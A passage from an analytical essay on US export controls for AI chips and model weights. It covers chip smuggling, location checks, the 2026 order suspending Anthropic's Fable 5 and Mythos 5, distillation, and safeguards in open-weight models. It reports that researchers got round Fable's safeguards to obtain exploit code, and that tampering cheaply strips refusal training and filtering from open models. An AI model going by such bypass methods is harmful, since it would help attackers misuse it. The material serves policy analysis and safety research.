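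Epoch AI combines the two and counts both chips and H100-equivalents, because a newer chip can do the work of several H100s. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, made a similar estimate by extending an earlier one from the Washington think tank CNAS (2025).

| Estimate | Period | Chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 140,000 (10,000 to several hundred thousand) | – |
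| ChinaTalk | 2024 and 2025 | 378,000 (191,000 to 1 million) | 452,000 (194,000 to 1.3 million) |
| Epoch AI | 2024 and 2025 | 466,000 (211,000 to 1.1 million) | 663,000 (294,000 to 1.6 million) |

The three agree fairly well, but they aren't independent. ChinaTalk built on CNAS's figure, and Epoch AI borrowed part of CNAS's method.

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of servers arriving from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion leaving for China. The $3.2 billion gap is consistent with large-scale smuggling, though the two countries' customs records may also differ for other reasons.

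### The main cases

Nearly nine-tenths of the computing power in Epoch AI's list of alleged diversions comes from two cases. In the larger one, American prosecutors charged several employees of Supermicro, a server manufacturer, with allegedly selling $2.5 billion of Nvidia servers to a front company that could not have stored or used so many and sent most of them on to China. According to the indictment, servers worth $510 million reached China in April and May 2025.

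The other case involves Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. According to Bloomberg, it imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia could find only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Nobody has shown publicly that the other 50,000 are in China. EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026) reports that members of Congress are examining whether officials mishandled the investigation.

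Courts have not yet tested most of the allegations. One exception is the case against a company called Hao Global, where a plea deal indicates that 1,776 H100s reached China. Singapore has charged three men with fraud, reportedly over chips meant for the Chinese AI company DeepSeek.

BIS finds smugglers through trade and licensing records, intelligence, tips, companies that report themselves, and visits to foreign buyers. Transformer calls BIS's resources for this work "extremely constrained". In 2025 US authorities also hid tracking devices in shipments that they thought smugglers might divert, according to Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025). That can work for a few suspicious shipments, but a tracker in the packaging can't locate the chips once somebody has unpacked them.

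Smuggling is profitable enough to be hard to deter. Epoch AI suggests that smuggled chips may sell for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price. At those prices, smugglers who buy $100 million worth of chips take in an extra $50 million to $100 million to cover their costs and profit. In Becker's terms, the income from the offense (Y) is huge, and the probability of conviction (p) is low for a shell company that can vanish.

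### Checking a location with a stopwatch

Location verification would let BIS check where an installed chip is. GPS is unsuitable because its signals don't get through data centre walls and are easy to fake. Most proposals instead measure how long the chip takes to respond to a message.

A trusted computer at a known place, called a landmark server, sends the chip a random challenge. The chip signs it with a secret key stored inside it and sends it back, which proves that this particular chip answered. Light travels through optical fibre at about 200 km per millisecond, and the signal has to go both ways. If the round trip takes t milliseconds, the chip can be no further away than

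200 × t ÷ 2 km.

A reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is within 1,000 km of the server. For example, a server in Singapore could check a chip that is meant to be just across the border in Malaysia. If the chip were in Hong Kong, about 2,600 km from the server, its reply over fibre would take at least 26 milliseconds, however good its connection.

A smuggler can make a chip seem further away by delaying its reply, but can't make it seem nearer, because light can't be made to travel faster through fibre. Radio links are faster than fibre, so a cautious regulator would use 300 km per millisecond, which increases the 1,000 km to 1,500 km. A slow reply doesn't prove that anyone has moved the chip, because cables take indirect routes and busy networks add delays, so a regulator needs servers fairly close to the data centres.

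Location checks are also less reliable near borders. Hanoi is less than 200 km from China, so even a chip that replied to a server there in 2 milliseconds could be in China rather than Vietnam. A chip in a crate or a warehouse is switched off, so it can't reply at all.

### The CSET study

*Tracking AI Chips*, which Feldgoise and two colleagues published through CSET in September 2026, compares five ways of checking where chips are: visiting them, having owners post them in for inspection, inspecting them by video, using the software that data centres already have for managing equipment, and geolocation. Geolocation includes GPS, guessing a chip's location from the networks it connects to, and timing how long signals take to travel.

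The researchers judged each method on whether it is verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only visits and signal timing meet all four criteria. In more than 10 million simulated scenarios, visits never found more diverted chips per dollar than timing did, though this result holds only within the range of costs and smuggling rates they simulated. They recommend timing for routine checks and visits to follow up suspicious results.

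CSET also warns that location checks have "significant shortcomings" that have received too little attention. Some controlled chips lack the secure area that would hold the key. R Street Institute's *The Export Control Cascade Part 2* summarises the study's three options for the rest. Signing the replies with ordinary software is cheap but the least secure option. Building the function into the hardware is the most secure, but does nothing for chips that customers already have. CSET prefers a compromise: updating the firmware, the basic software that runs inside the chip.

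Someone with a chip in a workshop may also be able to extract its key and use it to answer location checks from somewhere else. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel propose recognising each chip by characteristics of its hardware instead. Their method re-identified up to 100 percent of chips, but only in small tests.

Timing also doesn't show who is using a chip. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* points out that a processor in Singapore might be used by an American company or by an intermediary with ties to China. Even with perfect location checks, the November rule on data centres would therefore still depend on companies investigating their customers.

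CSET expects location checks to have a "feasible but non-trivial" cost. It estimates that a worldwide system would need between 39 and 500 landmark servers. Transformer cites an estimate of about $25,000 a year for each server, so 500 would cost about $12.5 million a year. That is 0.5% of the $2.5 billion in the Supermicro case, but it excludes the cost of investigators to follow up the results.

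### The Chip Security Act and Nvidia

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and members of both parties introduced it in the House. The version that a House committee passed in March 2026 gives the Commerce Department a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on exported AI chips, up from 180 days in the original bill.

The department could choose signal timing, but *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) notes that it could also settle for "periodic" inspections. Rehman, who has no legal background, objects that inspections must be random or at very short notice, or owners will have time to move things. The case of the smugglers who swapped serial numbers supports this objection.

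Congressional leaders agreed to attach the Act and two other chip bills to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. One of those two would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, first backed the chip bills on 3 December 2026, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal (2026) reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that his was the last approval needed to include them. As of 4 December, Congress had not passed the defence bill.

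Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, said in 2025 that there was no evidence of AI chip diversion. The company has also campaigned against "backdoors" and "kill switches". Its trade group, the Semiconductor Industry Association, called the Act's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026.

Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsored the Act, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had answered differently in private, reacting to the technical questions with "yeah, of course we can do this." They never put it in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when the magazine asked. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Was Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports* (2026) adds that Nvidia already offers customers a chip-monitoring tool that could indicate which country the chips are in.

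Foster is not a neutral source, since he wants the bill to pass, but his claim fits the other evidence that the checks are technically possible. Researchers have already demonstrated signal timing on H100s, and *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, concludes that a software-only version would be feasible and fairly cheap. Nvidia's stronger objection is that foreign customers may not trust a chip that reports to an American server. Chinese officials have already questioned Nvidia about the security of its chips.

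### Chips that enforce the rule themselves

A location check detects a chip in the wrong place. A stronger control would slow or disable the chip there, or require its owner to keep renewing a digitally signed licence. Such a control resembles the golf cart that cannot leave its path.

According to Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips*, methods of restricting where a chip runs are mature. It is much harder to make a method that can withstand attack by a government with its own laboratories. Major changes to a chip's design usually take two to three years, and the chips already in use would not have them.

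The potential for abuse is also greater. An attacker who took control of the shutdown system could switch off data centres worldwide, and a future American government could threaten to do the same in a trade dispute with an ally. R Street, a free-market think tank, argues that even location checks create new targets. Attackers could flood the landmark servers with traffic, and opening a communication path to the most protected part of a chip might expose the data it protects, including data belonging to customers who have done nothing wrong.

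The Chip Security Act states that nothing in it requires a kill switch or any other mechanism that could hinder a chip's functions, according to *The Chip Security Act*, a defence of the bill by the CAIS Action Fund, a campaign group. Without such a mechanism, a hacked or misused system can do less damage, but a smuggled chip keeps working.

### Have the controls held China back?

Epoch AI's figures imply that by the end of 2025 China had legally bought or made AI chips equivalent to about 1.2 million Nvidia H100s. Smuggling added the equivalent of roughly 660,000 more, an increase of about half. Epoch AI estimates that the smuggled chips provide 3 percent of the world's computing power for AI, so China's total of nearly 1.9 million would provide about 8 percent. That is a small share for the world's second-largest economy, although it excludes the computing power that Chinese companies rent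 abroad.

Supporters can also point to the prices of smuggled chips, which suggest that some Chinese developers have paid much more than their American competitors. China has trouble replacing these chips with its own. According to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, American controls on chipmaking equipment raise the cost of producing Chinese chips, and the software for those chips is full of bugs and poorly documented. Epoch AI expects Chinese developers to prefer Western chips, when they can get them, for at least a few more years.

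Critics reply that the controls push China to become self-sufficient. Transformer reported in 2025 that the country planned to triple its production of AI chips the following year. Chatham House thinks the grey market is growing faster than authorities can contain it, and that people will get around any single point of control. Chinese companies make the best open-weight models, which were only about three months behind the leading public models in December. The controls did not prevent this, though nobody knows how far behind those companies would be if they could buy chips freely.

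Selling China more chips doesn't seem to make it stop developing its own. Tang and Tran (2026), in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, conclude that the H200 decision eases Chinese companies' shortage in the short term without slowing the country's effort to replace American technology. In November, about 600,000 H200s sat in Hong Kong while Beijing decided whether to let them in, according to a Reuters report cited by Crawford (2026) in *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?*. This weakens the case for loosening the controls to keep China dependent. If China will build its own industry either way, the controls still delay it somewhat.

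How much that delay matters depends on what the chips are used for. A given stock of chips becomes more useful every year as compute needs fall, and a single smuggled server can run an already trained model. The controls are much better suited to limiting how many very large models China can train and how many copies of them it can run.

So far, chips support the prediction that control over scarce goods outlasts control over information. The smuggling is enormous, but smugglers still have to get every chip across a border, whereas anyone can download an open-weight model. In Epoch AI's central estimate, most of China's computing power came from sources other than smuggling. But a Chinese company that rents a chip in Malaysia gets most of the benefit without importing it, so rules about shipping hardware don't apply. The chips will also become less scarce if Chinese factories catch up.

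### Do location checks replace the law?

Judging by the earlier cases, a technical control lasts if the owner of the machine wants it. Most data centre owners don't want to send their chips to China, so location checks resemble banknote detection in copiers more than copy protection on CDs. But the owners who want to evade the checks have far more money than a typical counterfeiter. Extracting the key from one chip would help a smuggler with only that chip, but a flaw in the shared firmware could help every smuggler.

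Governments could give chip owners a reason to want location checks. *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, from rebuilding.tech, proposes easier access to chips for buyers in friendly countries who accept the checks. BIS moved towards this when it made one kind of authorisation depend on the applicant being able to show that its chips had stayed in the approved country. No general requirement for location checks is in force yet, so the prediction about owners is still untested for chips.

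Location checks help people enforce the law, but even if they work perfectly, they don't replace enforcement as spam filters did. A filter blocks a message without anyone finding the sender, whereas a location check can only show that a chip is missing or in the wrong place. Somebody still has to investigate, find the seller and bring a case. Only a chip that switched itself off would come close to replacing enforcement. In Becker's terms, location checks raise p, the probability of conviction. CSET describes the benefits similarly, as leads for investigators and extra costs for smugglers, and Feldgoise calls the amount of smuggling the checks would deter "unknowable".

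Leads are of little use if officials don't act on them. Nvidia found that it couldn't account for tens of thousands of Megaspeed's chips, and Congress is still asking what the government did about it. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign policy think tank, told Transformer in 2025 that location checks make sense only if the US government wants to restrict China's access to chips, and that it might not want to for much longer. The administration later agreed to consider selling China the H200, and ten months after that it restricted the data centres where Chinese companies rent chips.

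## Controls on model weights from 2024 to 2026

The weights of a large AI model are easier to smuggle than chips. They fit on a hard drive, and anyone who has them can send them abroad over the internet, while moving a thousand chips to China takes a front company, false paperwork and a cargo flight. The US government has tried to control weights anyway, and its chances of success depend mostly on who already has a copy.

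Most leading American developers keep their weights secret and run their models on their own servers, where customers pay to send questions and get answers. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* points out that controlling the weights isn't enough, because a foreign adversary may not need them if the hosted model will answer its questions.

Other developers publish their weights, usually with a licence, but withhold some or all of the training recipe, according to ComplexDiscovery. Withholding the recipe makes it harder to build the next model but doesn't stop anyone from running one they have already downloaded.

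| | Weights kept secret | Access through a hosted service | Weights published |
|---|---|---|---|
| What an outsider can get | Nothing, without stealing it | Answers | A full copy to run and alter |
| Who can stop further use | The developer | The developer | Nobody, for copies already downloaded |
| Main leak | Theft | Distillation | – |
| US export control | Rule of January 2025, dropped in May | Letter of June 2026, withdrawn after 18 days | Exempt from both |

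### The 2025 rule on closed weights

The Biden administration considered published model weights first. In July 2024 the NTIA, the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, advised against restricting them for now. It did not think the evidence justified limits, but it wanted the government to monitor the risks and be ready to act if they grew.

The AI diffusion rule introduced controls on closed model weights in January 2025. According to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025), companies would have needed a licence to send a closed model's weights anywhere in the world if its training took 10²⁶ operations or more. That is about 2.6 times the estimate for Llama 3.1's training. Companies based in the United States and 18 friendly countries and territories could mostly have avoided the licence by storing the weights in a facility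 that met the government's security standards. BIS would normally have refused licences to everyone else. The storage condition fitted one of the rule's aims, which CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* describes as closing the gap that let hackers steal weights.

The rule exempted published weights, in line with BIS's long-standing policy on published software. It also exempted any closed model less powerful than the best open-weight one, so each strong open release would have exempted more closed models. Open-weight models were only months behind, so the rule would probably have covered a typical leading model for less than a year. This left a very narrow class of models under control, as *The Open-Weight Paradox* objects, but there is little point in licensing a model when anybody can download a better one.

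Enforcement would have been hard too. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, notes that export authorities find software transfers much harder to detect than shipments of goods, and may need digital forensics to prove that a transfer happened.

Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with the rule, but on 13 May the Trump administration announced that it was dropping the whole framework, so the rule was never tested in practice.

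### The letter to Anthropic

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of one model. Claude Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards against use in hacking. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of organisations that use it to find and fix software flaws. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), researchers at Amazon then found a way round some of Fable's safeguards. They got it to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. The government heard about their report.

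On 12 June 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter barring it from giving any foreign national access to Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5 without a licence. He warned of criminal and civil penalties, according to PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models* (2026). The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls it the first known use of American export controls against a specific frontier model.

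Anthropic switched both models off for everyone, including Americans, because the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to check each user's nationality in real time. Checking logins would not have been enough, since a foreign employee might be using Fable through an internal tool or automated program without knowing it. Greenberg Traurig warned companies to look for tools and programs that sent requests to the models.

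Accounts differ on how dangerous the method was. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the method essentially consisted of asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws, and that the demonstration the company reviewed found only minor, known vulnerabilities. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), summarising press reports, describes a more serious worry that the method gave access to the model's unrestricted hacking abilities, including finding unknown flaws and writing working attacks.

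Anthropic then gave the same tasks to weaker models. Every model it tested could demonstrate how to exploit the flaw, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7. Anthropic had an interest in that result, and the test doesn't show what else a skilled attacker could have got out of Fable with the same trick. Still, it is evidence that the behaviour in Amazon's report was not unusual for a model by June 2026.

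Lutnick sent a second letter on 26 June, which let a group of trusted partners and their foreign employees use Mythos 5. Anthropic's own foreign employees also regained access. Meanwhile, OpenAI was limiting its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said this "isn't quite the process that we think is optimal."

The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable was available worldwide again the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99 percent of the time, though it also blocked more harmless requests. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Anthropic agreed to other conditions: looking for security risks, working with the government on procedures for future models, and reporting malicious activity. Lutnick kept the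 option of reimposing the controls.

Enforcement took only one letter. Anthropic complied within hours, withdrawing a product that it said it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people, whereas the three-year investigation of Philip Zimmermann had not removed any copies of PGP from circulation.

But the letter stopped only one model, and similar abilities were available elsewhere. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* argues that an export control works only on something that exists in one place. Britain's AI Security Institute had found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which the order did not cover, could complete a simulated attack on a company's network in one or two of ten attempts (accounts differ). An earlier version of Mythos succeeded in three. In the week of the ban, Moonshot released a coding version of Kimi K2.7 under a permissive licence, and another Chinese company,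 Z.ai, published a strong model days later. The article concedes that none of these models had been shown to equal Mythos, and that making access harder and slower has some value.

The order may also have made the next one less effective. Some European lawmakers called it a "kill switch" and a reason for Europe to have its own AI. A foreign company that fears another such order has good reason to prefer a model whose weights it can keep on its own servers.

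### Is an answer an export?

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it now needs a licence for something. The letter cited a 2018 law that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security, and a regulation on items that might reach the military intelligence agencies of countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown found no precedent for using these grounds against every foreign national.

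In any case, both depend on Anthropic having exported something. The rules cover sending an item out of the country and releasing technology or source code to a foreigner inside it (a "deemed export"). Someone using Fable never sees the weights, the design or the source code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* therefore calls it a considerable stretch to treat this use as a release. BIS wrote in 2016 that merely potential access to technology doesn't count as a release. In three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014, it had also found that using cloud software remotely was not an export. Congress was considering a bill to give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that BIS didn't already have it.

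The government could reply that access can give a rival something close to a copy, because the rival can train its own model on the answers. The Harvard essay compares this with working back to source code from object code, the form of a program that a computer runs. Engineers can do this laboriously, but the rule on deemed exports does not cover object code.

A better argument for the government may be that some answers are themselves controlled technology. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, considers the legal authority plausible but the facts unclear, and has raised the possibility that an answer could count as controlled technology if somebody needs it to develop a controlled item. Some evidence suggests that models give such answers. With help from an expert on the rules for defence exports, the Law Reform Institute asked models from four leading American developers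 straightforward questions about military equipment. Each model produced information that the rules would probably cover in at least one category, though nobody tested the information by building anything. However, this argument would justify restricting only particular answers, while Lutnick's letter required a licence for the models themselves.

Loveless (2026), in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, gives the practical case for the order, which is that officials who fear a dangerous leak should stop it first and argue about the technical merits later. That seems fair for a few days, but less so for nearly three weeks. Tech Policy Press worries about the longer term, because making rules through orders to single companies skips the public consultation that normally precedes regulation.

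No court settled these legal questions. According to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June and dropped its case once access returned. Daniel Bernstein's case against the encryption controls had also ended without settling the law. BIS avoided the question of what counts as an export in its November rule on data centres by requiring a licence for supplying the chips, since shipping a chip abroad is plainly an export.

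### Theft and distillation

A closed model stays closed only until somebody steals the weights. In 2023 Meta shared the weights of its first Llama model with approved researchers, and about a week later somebody posted them online. A spy agency would have more reason to keep stolen weights to itself, so theft by a government wouldn't necessarily make a model public.

Developers can limit how many employees have access to the weights, encrypt stored copies and watch for unusual transfers. They can also take advantage of the size of the file. Suppose that the weights take up a terabyte, or 8 trillion bits, and that the developer lets no more than 10 million bits a second leave the servers that hold them. Copying the weights out would take

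8 trillion ÷ 10 million = 800,000 seconds ≈ 9 days,

even if the thief used the whole connection. Answers in text are tiny by comparison, so a limit like this need not bother customers much. It does nothing about an employee who walks out with a hard drive.

Distillation requires only customer accounts and a huge number of questions, not a break-in. Anthropic has repeatedly said that foreign laboratories such as DeepSeek distill its models. In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, accused Moonshot of doing so too. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) recounts that he said Moonshot had used a platform designed to avoid detection and relied on restricted Nvidia servers that it reached through Thailand.

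Stopping distillation is a bit like filtering spam. The developer wants to stop it, owns the servers and can see every message. It can look for accounts that send masses of similar questions, check who is paying, close suspicious accounts and show users less of the model's reasoning. Rivals can respond as spammers did with botnets, by spreading their questions over so many accounts that each looks like an ordinary customer. The filter must let through the many honest businesses that send millions of requests, and it has to work early, because a rival keeps the answers it collected before the developer closed its accounts.

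Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions within hours of Kratsios's accusation. "Open source is not open season on American IP," he said. He also mentioned the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that American firms often need a licence to supply. Moonshot already needed a licence to import the best American chips, so a listing might have hurt it mainly by cutting off other goods and software. The November chip rules, which covered Thailand, probably did more to restrict the route Kratsios described.

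### The dispute over Chinese open models

Moonshot publishes its weights, so the argument about copying soon became one about open models. Some officials suggested export controls and other restrictions on Chinese open models in retaliation for distillation. Nvidia, which sells the chips that people use to run open models, led a campaign in their defence with a new group called the Little Tech Association, according to Tech Policy Press. An industry letter that summer opposed broad limits on open models.

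The campaign seems to have won more than it asked for. In August the White House was finishing a framework under which developers would voluntarily let the government test their most advanced models for cybersecurity risks. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) cites three people familiar with the policy as saying that the framework would not apply to open-weight models. Tech Policy Press attributes the exemption partly to the campaign and says the review should cover open-weight models.

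The exemption looks backwards, because a test before release matters more for published weights than for hosted models. If a hosted model turns out to be dangerous, the developer can switch it off, as Anthropic did in June, but nobody can switch off published weights. One defence of the exemption is that open models are months behind closed ones, so testers will probably have already seen the same abilities in a closed model. That helps only if someone uses those months to prepare, and it doesn't stop anyone from publishing an open model with the same abilities.

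The administration had still not published the framework in mid-October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, called it a "de facto" licensing system and noted that it was unclear which models it covered. A ban on Chinese models had made no progress by the autumn. Meyers (2026), in *Where the Weight Lies*, was still asking in November what a ban would look like and whether anyone could implement it. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro that month despite Bessent's threats. Chinese developers have commercial reasons to keep releasing weights. Sharma (2026), in *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, describes a strategy of giving the weights away and selling related products, as Huawei did with telecoms equipment.

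### What a restriction could reach

Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, accepts that developers lose control of model weights once they publish them, but argues that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints. Before publication, governments could restrict access to the thousands of chips needed to train a leading model, or to another company's hosted service, which is needed to distill one. Only a few companies can train a leading open-weight model, so a government with power over them could also require tests before release. After publication, the largest models still need expensive servers to run. The International Center for Law & Economics thinks policymakers pay too much attention to chips and too little to the places where people use AI, such as cloud services and identity systems.

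The companies publishing the best open weights are in China, which makes them hard for the American government to control. It could forbid Americans to use these weights, but the ban would probably work the way the encryption rules did. Firms would comply, while hobbyists and criminals would download the files anyway. Just Security argues that controls on American open models would require developers to check who their users are, which would end open access while doing little about misuse at home.

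The case for restriction is that published weights can't be recalled, so a government can correct the mistake of delaying a harmless model but not the mistake of allowing a dangerous one. If a model would let a small group start a pandemic, it doesn't matter much that nearly everyone who downloads it is harmless. This is a good argument for testing open models before release and blocking the few that fail badly. It is much stronger for a rule that China also adopts, because an American rule alone only delays access until a Chinese developer publishes a similar model.

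A licensing rule would also revive the free-speech argument from the encryption cases. Courts protected source code partly because programmers use it to explain ideas to each other. Weights are billions of numbers that nobody can read, which makes them look more like object code, though researchers publish them to share their results. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, thinks it is unclear whether weights are speech, but would build the usual protections into any licensing regime anyway. When officials require permission to publish, those protections normally include clear criteria, a quick decision and prompt court review. Sanctions raise a separate legal problem, because the main sanctions law bars the government from controlling "informational materials", and people who wanted to download a Chinese model could argue that its weights qualify.

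### Secrets, services and copies

Published weights fit well with the first prediction from the earlier cases, that control over copies of information fails before control over scarce physical goods. No American measure has taken back a downloaded copy, while the chip controls, despite smuggling, still make Chinese developers pay more for less computing power. Just Security similarly argues that export controls still hamper chipmaking but can't determine who leads in AI while open weights spread around the world.

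The June order fits this pattern less well. A model is information, yet Lutnick got control of Fable faster and more completely than BIS has ever controlled chips. In *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026), Michael Aaron Cody contrasts chips, which are heavy and come from a few manufacturers, with a trained model, a file that anyone can send in seconds. That is true of Kimi, but Fable's customers never had the file. They had access to Anthropic's servers, which could be withdrawn, just as Spotify's subscribers lose access to its music when they stop paying.

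The prediction should therefore depend on how many people hold a copy of the weights. Secret weights on one company's servers can be easier to control than chips, at least until somebody steals them, while published weights are far harder to control than chips. The 2025 rule on closed weights provides no evidence for or against this, because the government dropped it before anyone had to comply.

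Control over a hosted model also lasts only as long as nobody else can offer the same abilities. Open-weight models were about four to seven months behind at hacking in 2026. Even if Lutnick had kept Fable 5 switched off permanently, people could probably have downloaded a model about as good at hacking within a year.

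## Safeguards inside public models, and norms about releasing them

A company that runs a model on its own servers can use filters to check every request and answer. Someone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without those filters, so any safeguard meant to stay with the model has to be built into its weights. The user can then try to remove that safeguard with further training.

Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) accept in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that enough further training on enough data can undo any safeguard. The realistic aim is to make undoing safeguards more trouble than it is worth, and developers have three main ways of trying.

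The most common safeguard is to train the model to refuse harmful requests. Late in training, the developer shows it examples of such requests paired with refusals. The dangerous knowledge remains in the model, but the model is trained to withhold it. Further training can undo many refusals, sometimes by accident. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, warn that a company can weaken a model's refusals merely by adapting it to harmless work.

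Developers can also use training that makes a harmful ability harder to restore. In one such method, circuit breaking, the developer trains the model on both ordinary and dangerous text. The training preserves the model's internal activity on ordinary text but pushes that activity in an unrelated direction on dangerous text, so that the model can no longer use the dangerous information it contains.

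The remaining option is to leave dangerous material out of the training data. An ability is extremely hard to remove once a model has it, according to *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), so it may be easier never to teach it. A model that refuses still contains the knowledge, just as a copy-protected CD still contains the song, whereas a filtered model is more like a CD with a track missing.

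### Leaving dangerous biology out

The best-known test of filtering is *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens of text. They trained one on all the text, and removed documents related to biological weapons before training the others.

Their filter started with a list of suspicious terms, such as "pathogen". The strict version discarded every document containing at least two of them, about 8 percent of the documents in the main training stage. A gentler version used a small AI classifier to let harmless documents back into the final stage. Filtering took less than 1 percent of the computing power used for training.

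The researchers then tested the models on multiple-choice questions about biology that is harmless in itself but close to dangerous topics. Always choosing the longest answer scored 46 percent on the standard questions, compared with 25 percent for random guessing, so the researchers dropped questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. They also ran a harder version in which the model could not compare the choices. The filtered models did about as well as chance on that version. Filtering did not noticeably harm their other abilities.

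To simulate an attack, the researchers then trained the models on the kind of text they had removed. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of this training on about 300 million tokens, more than ten times what earlier safeguards could withstand. Circuit breaking soon failed even when the extra training was unrelated to biology, but the filtered models still lacked the removed knowledge.

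However, a filtered model can still answer questions about a scientific abstract if it is given one. Adding circuit breaking helped with this, but no combination of defences stopped an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the documents. Teaching the models false biology did not clearly help.

These models were small and far from the best of their size, and the questions tested facts, not the ability to make anything. Filtering also seems to work better on precise knowledge than on general behaviour. Other researchers who filtered out toxic text found that their models were sometimes easier to trick afterwards.

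### What it costs to undo a safeguard

Safeguards that developers add after the main training have generally done poorly in independent tests. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tried nine kinds of tampering on 21 open-weight models, five of which had special defences. Every model complied with harmful requests after at least one kind of tampering, while keeping most of its general ability. They also note that inventors of defences often report that their defences withstand thousands of training steps or more, but that outside testers usually break them within several hundred.

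Filtering lasts longer, though it may still be cheap to undo. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, removed viral proteins from the training data of models that predict how proteins behave. The models became worse at predictions about viruses and stayed about as good at everything else, and the effect grew with the size of the model. Retraining on the missing proteins restored the lost performance. This cost more for larger models, but even for the largest, with 3 billion weights, it took at most 20 hours on one H100 chip:

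20 hours × $4 an hour = $80.

Maiwald and colleagues also estimate that undoing the filter in *Deep Ignorance* would cost less than $100 in computing.

O'Brien and colleagues anticipated this objection. They agree that 10,000 steps is not many, but think an attacker's main difficulty would be finding good training data. The collection they used, together with its test questions, cost more than $200,000 to make. That collection was fairly harmless, and dangerous material should be harder to put together. The argument is reasonable where the knowledge is scarce, but it doesn't apply to the protein models, because the missing proteins were in a public database.

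Both experiments used small models. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, about 900 times as many as the largest protein model, and retraining it takes a lot of hardware and expertise. For models of that size, Tse and colleagues expect the risk of tampering to come mainly from well-resourced groups.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro

In October 2026 Moonshot tried removing security data from the training of one of the best open-weight models in the world. It had noticed that its models got better at hacking the longer it trained them. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) explains that the company traced this to security material in the general training data and to security tasks the model practised on. Moonshot removed both and kept the ordinary programming work.

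It then measured the effect on its own test, which uses recently disclosed flaws in real software such as the Linux kernel. The model gets the source code, the finished program and a short hint, and has three attempts to take control of the program. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives these scores:

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the previous version | 33.3% |
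| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the removal | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |

The removal did have an effect, since the released model failed twice as many tasks as the unfiltered one. But hacking ability had risen by 57.2 points between versions, and the removal took back only 9.5 of them:

9.5 ÷ 57.2 ≈ 17 percent.

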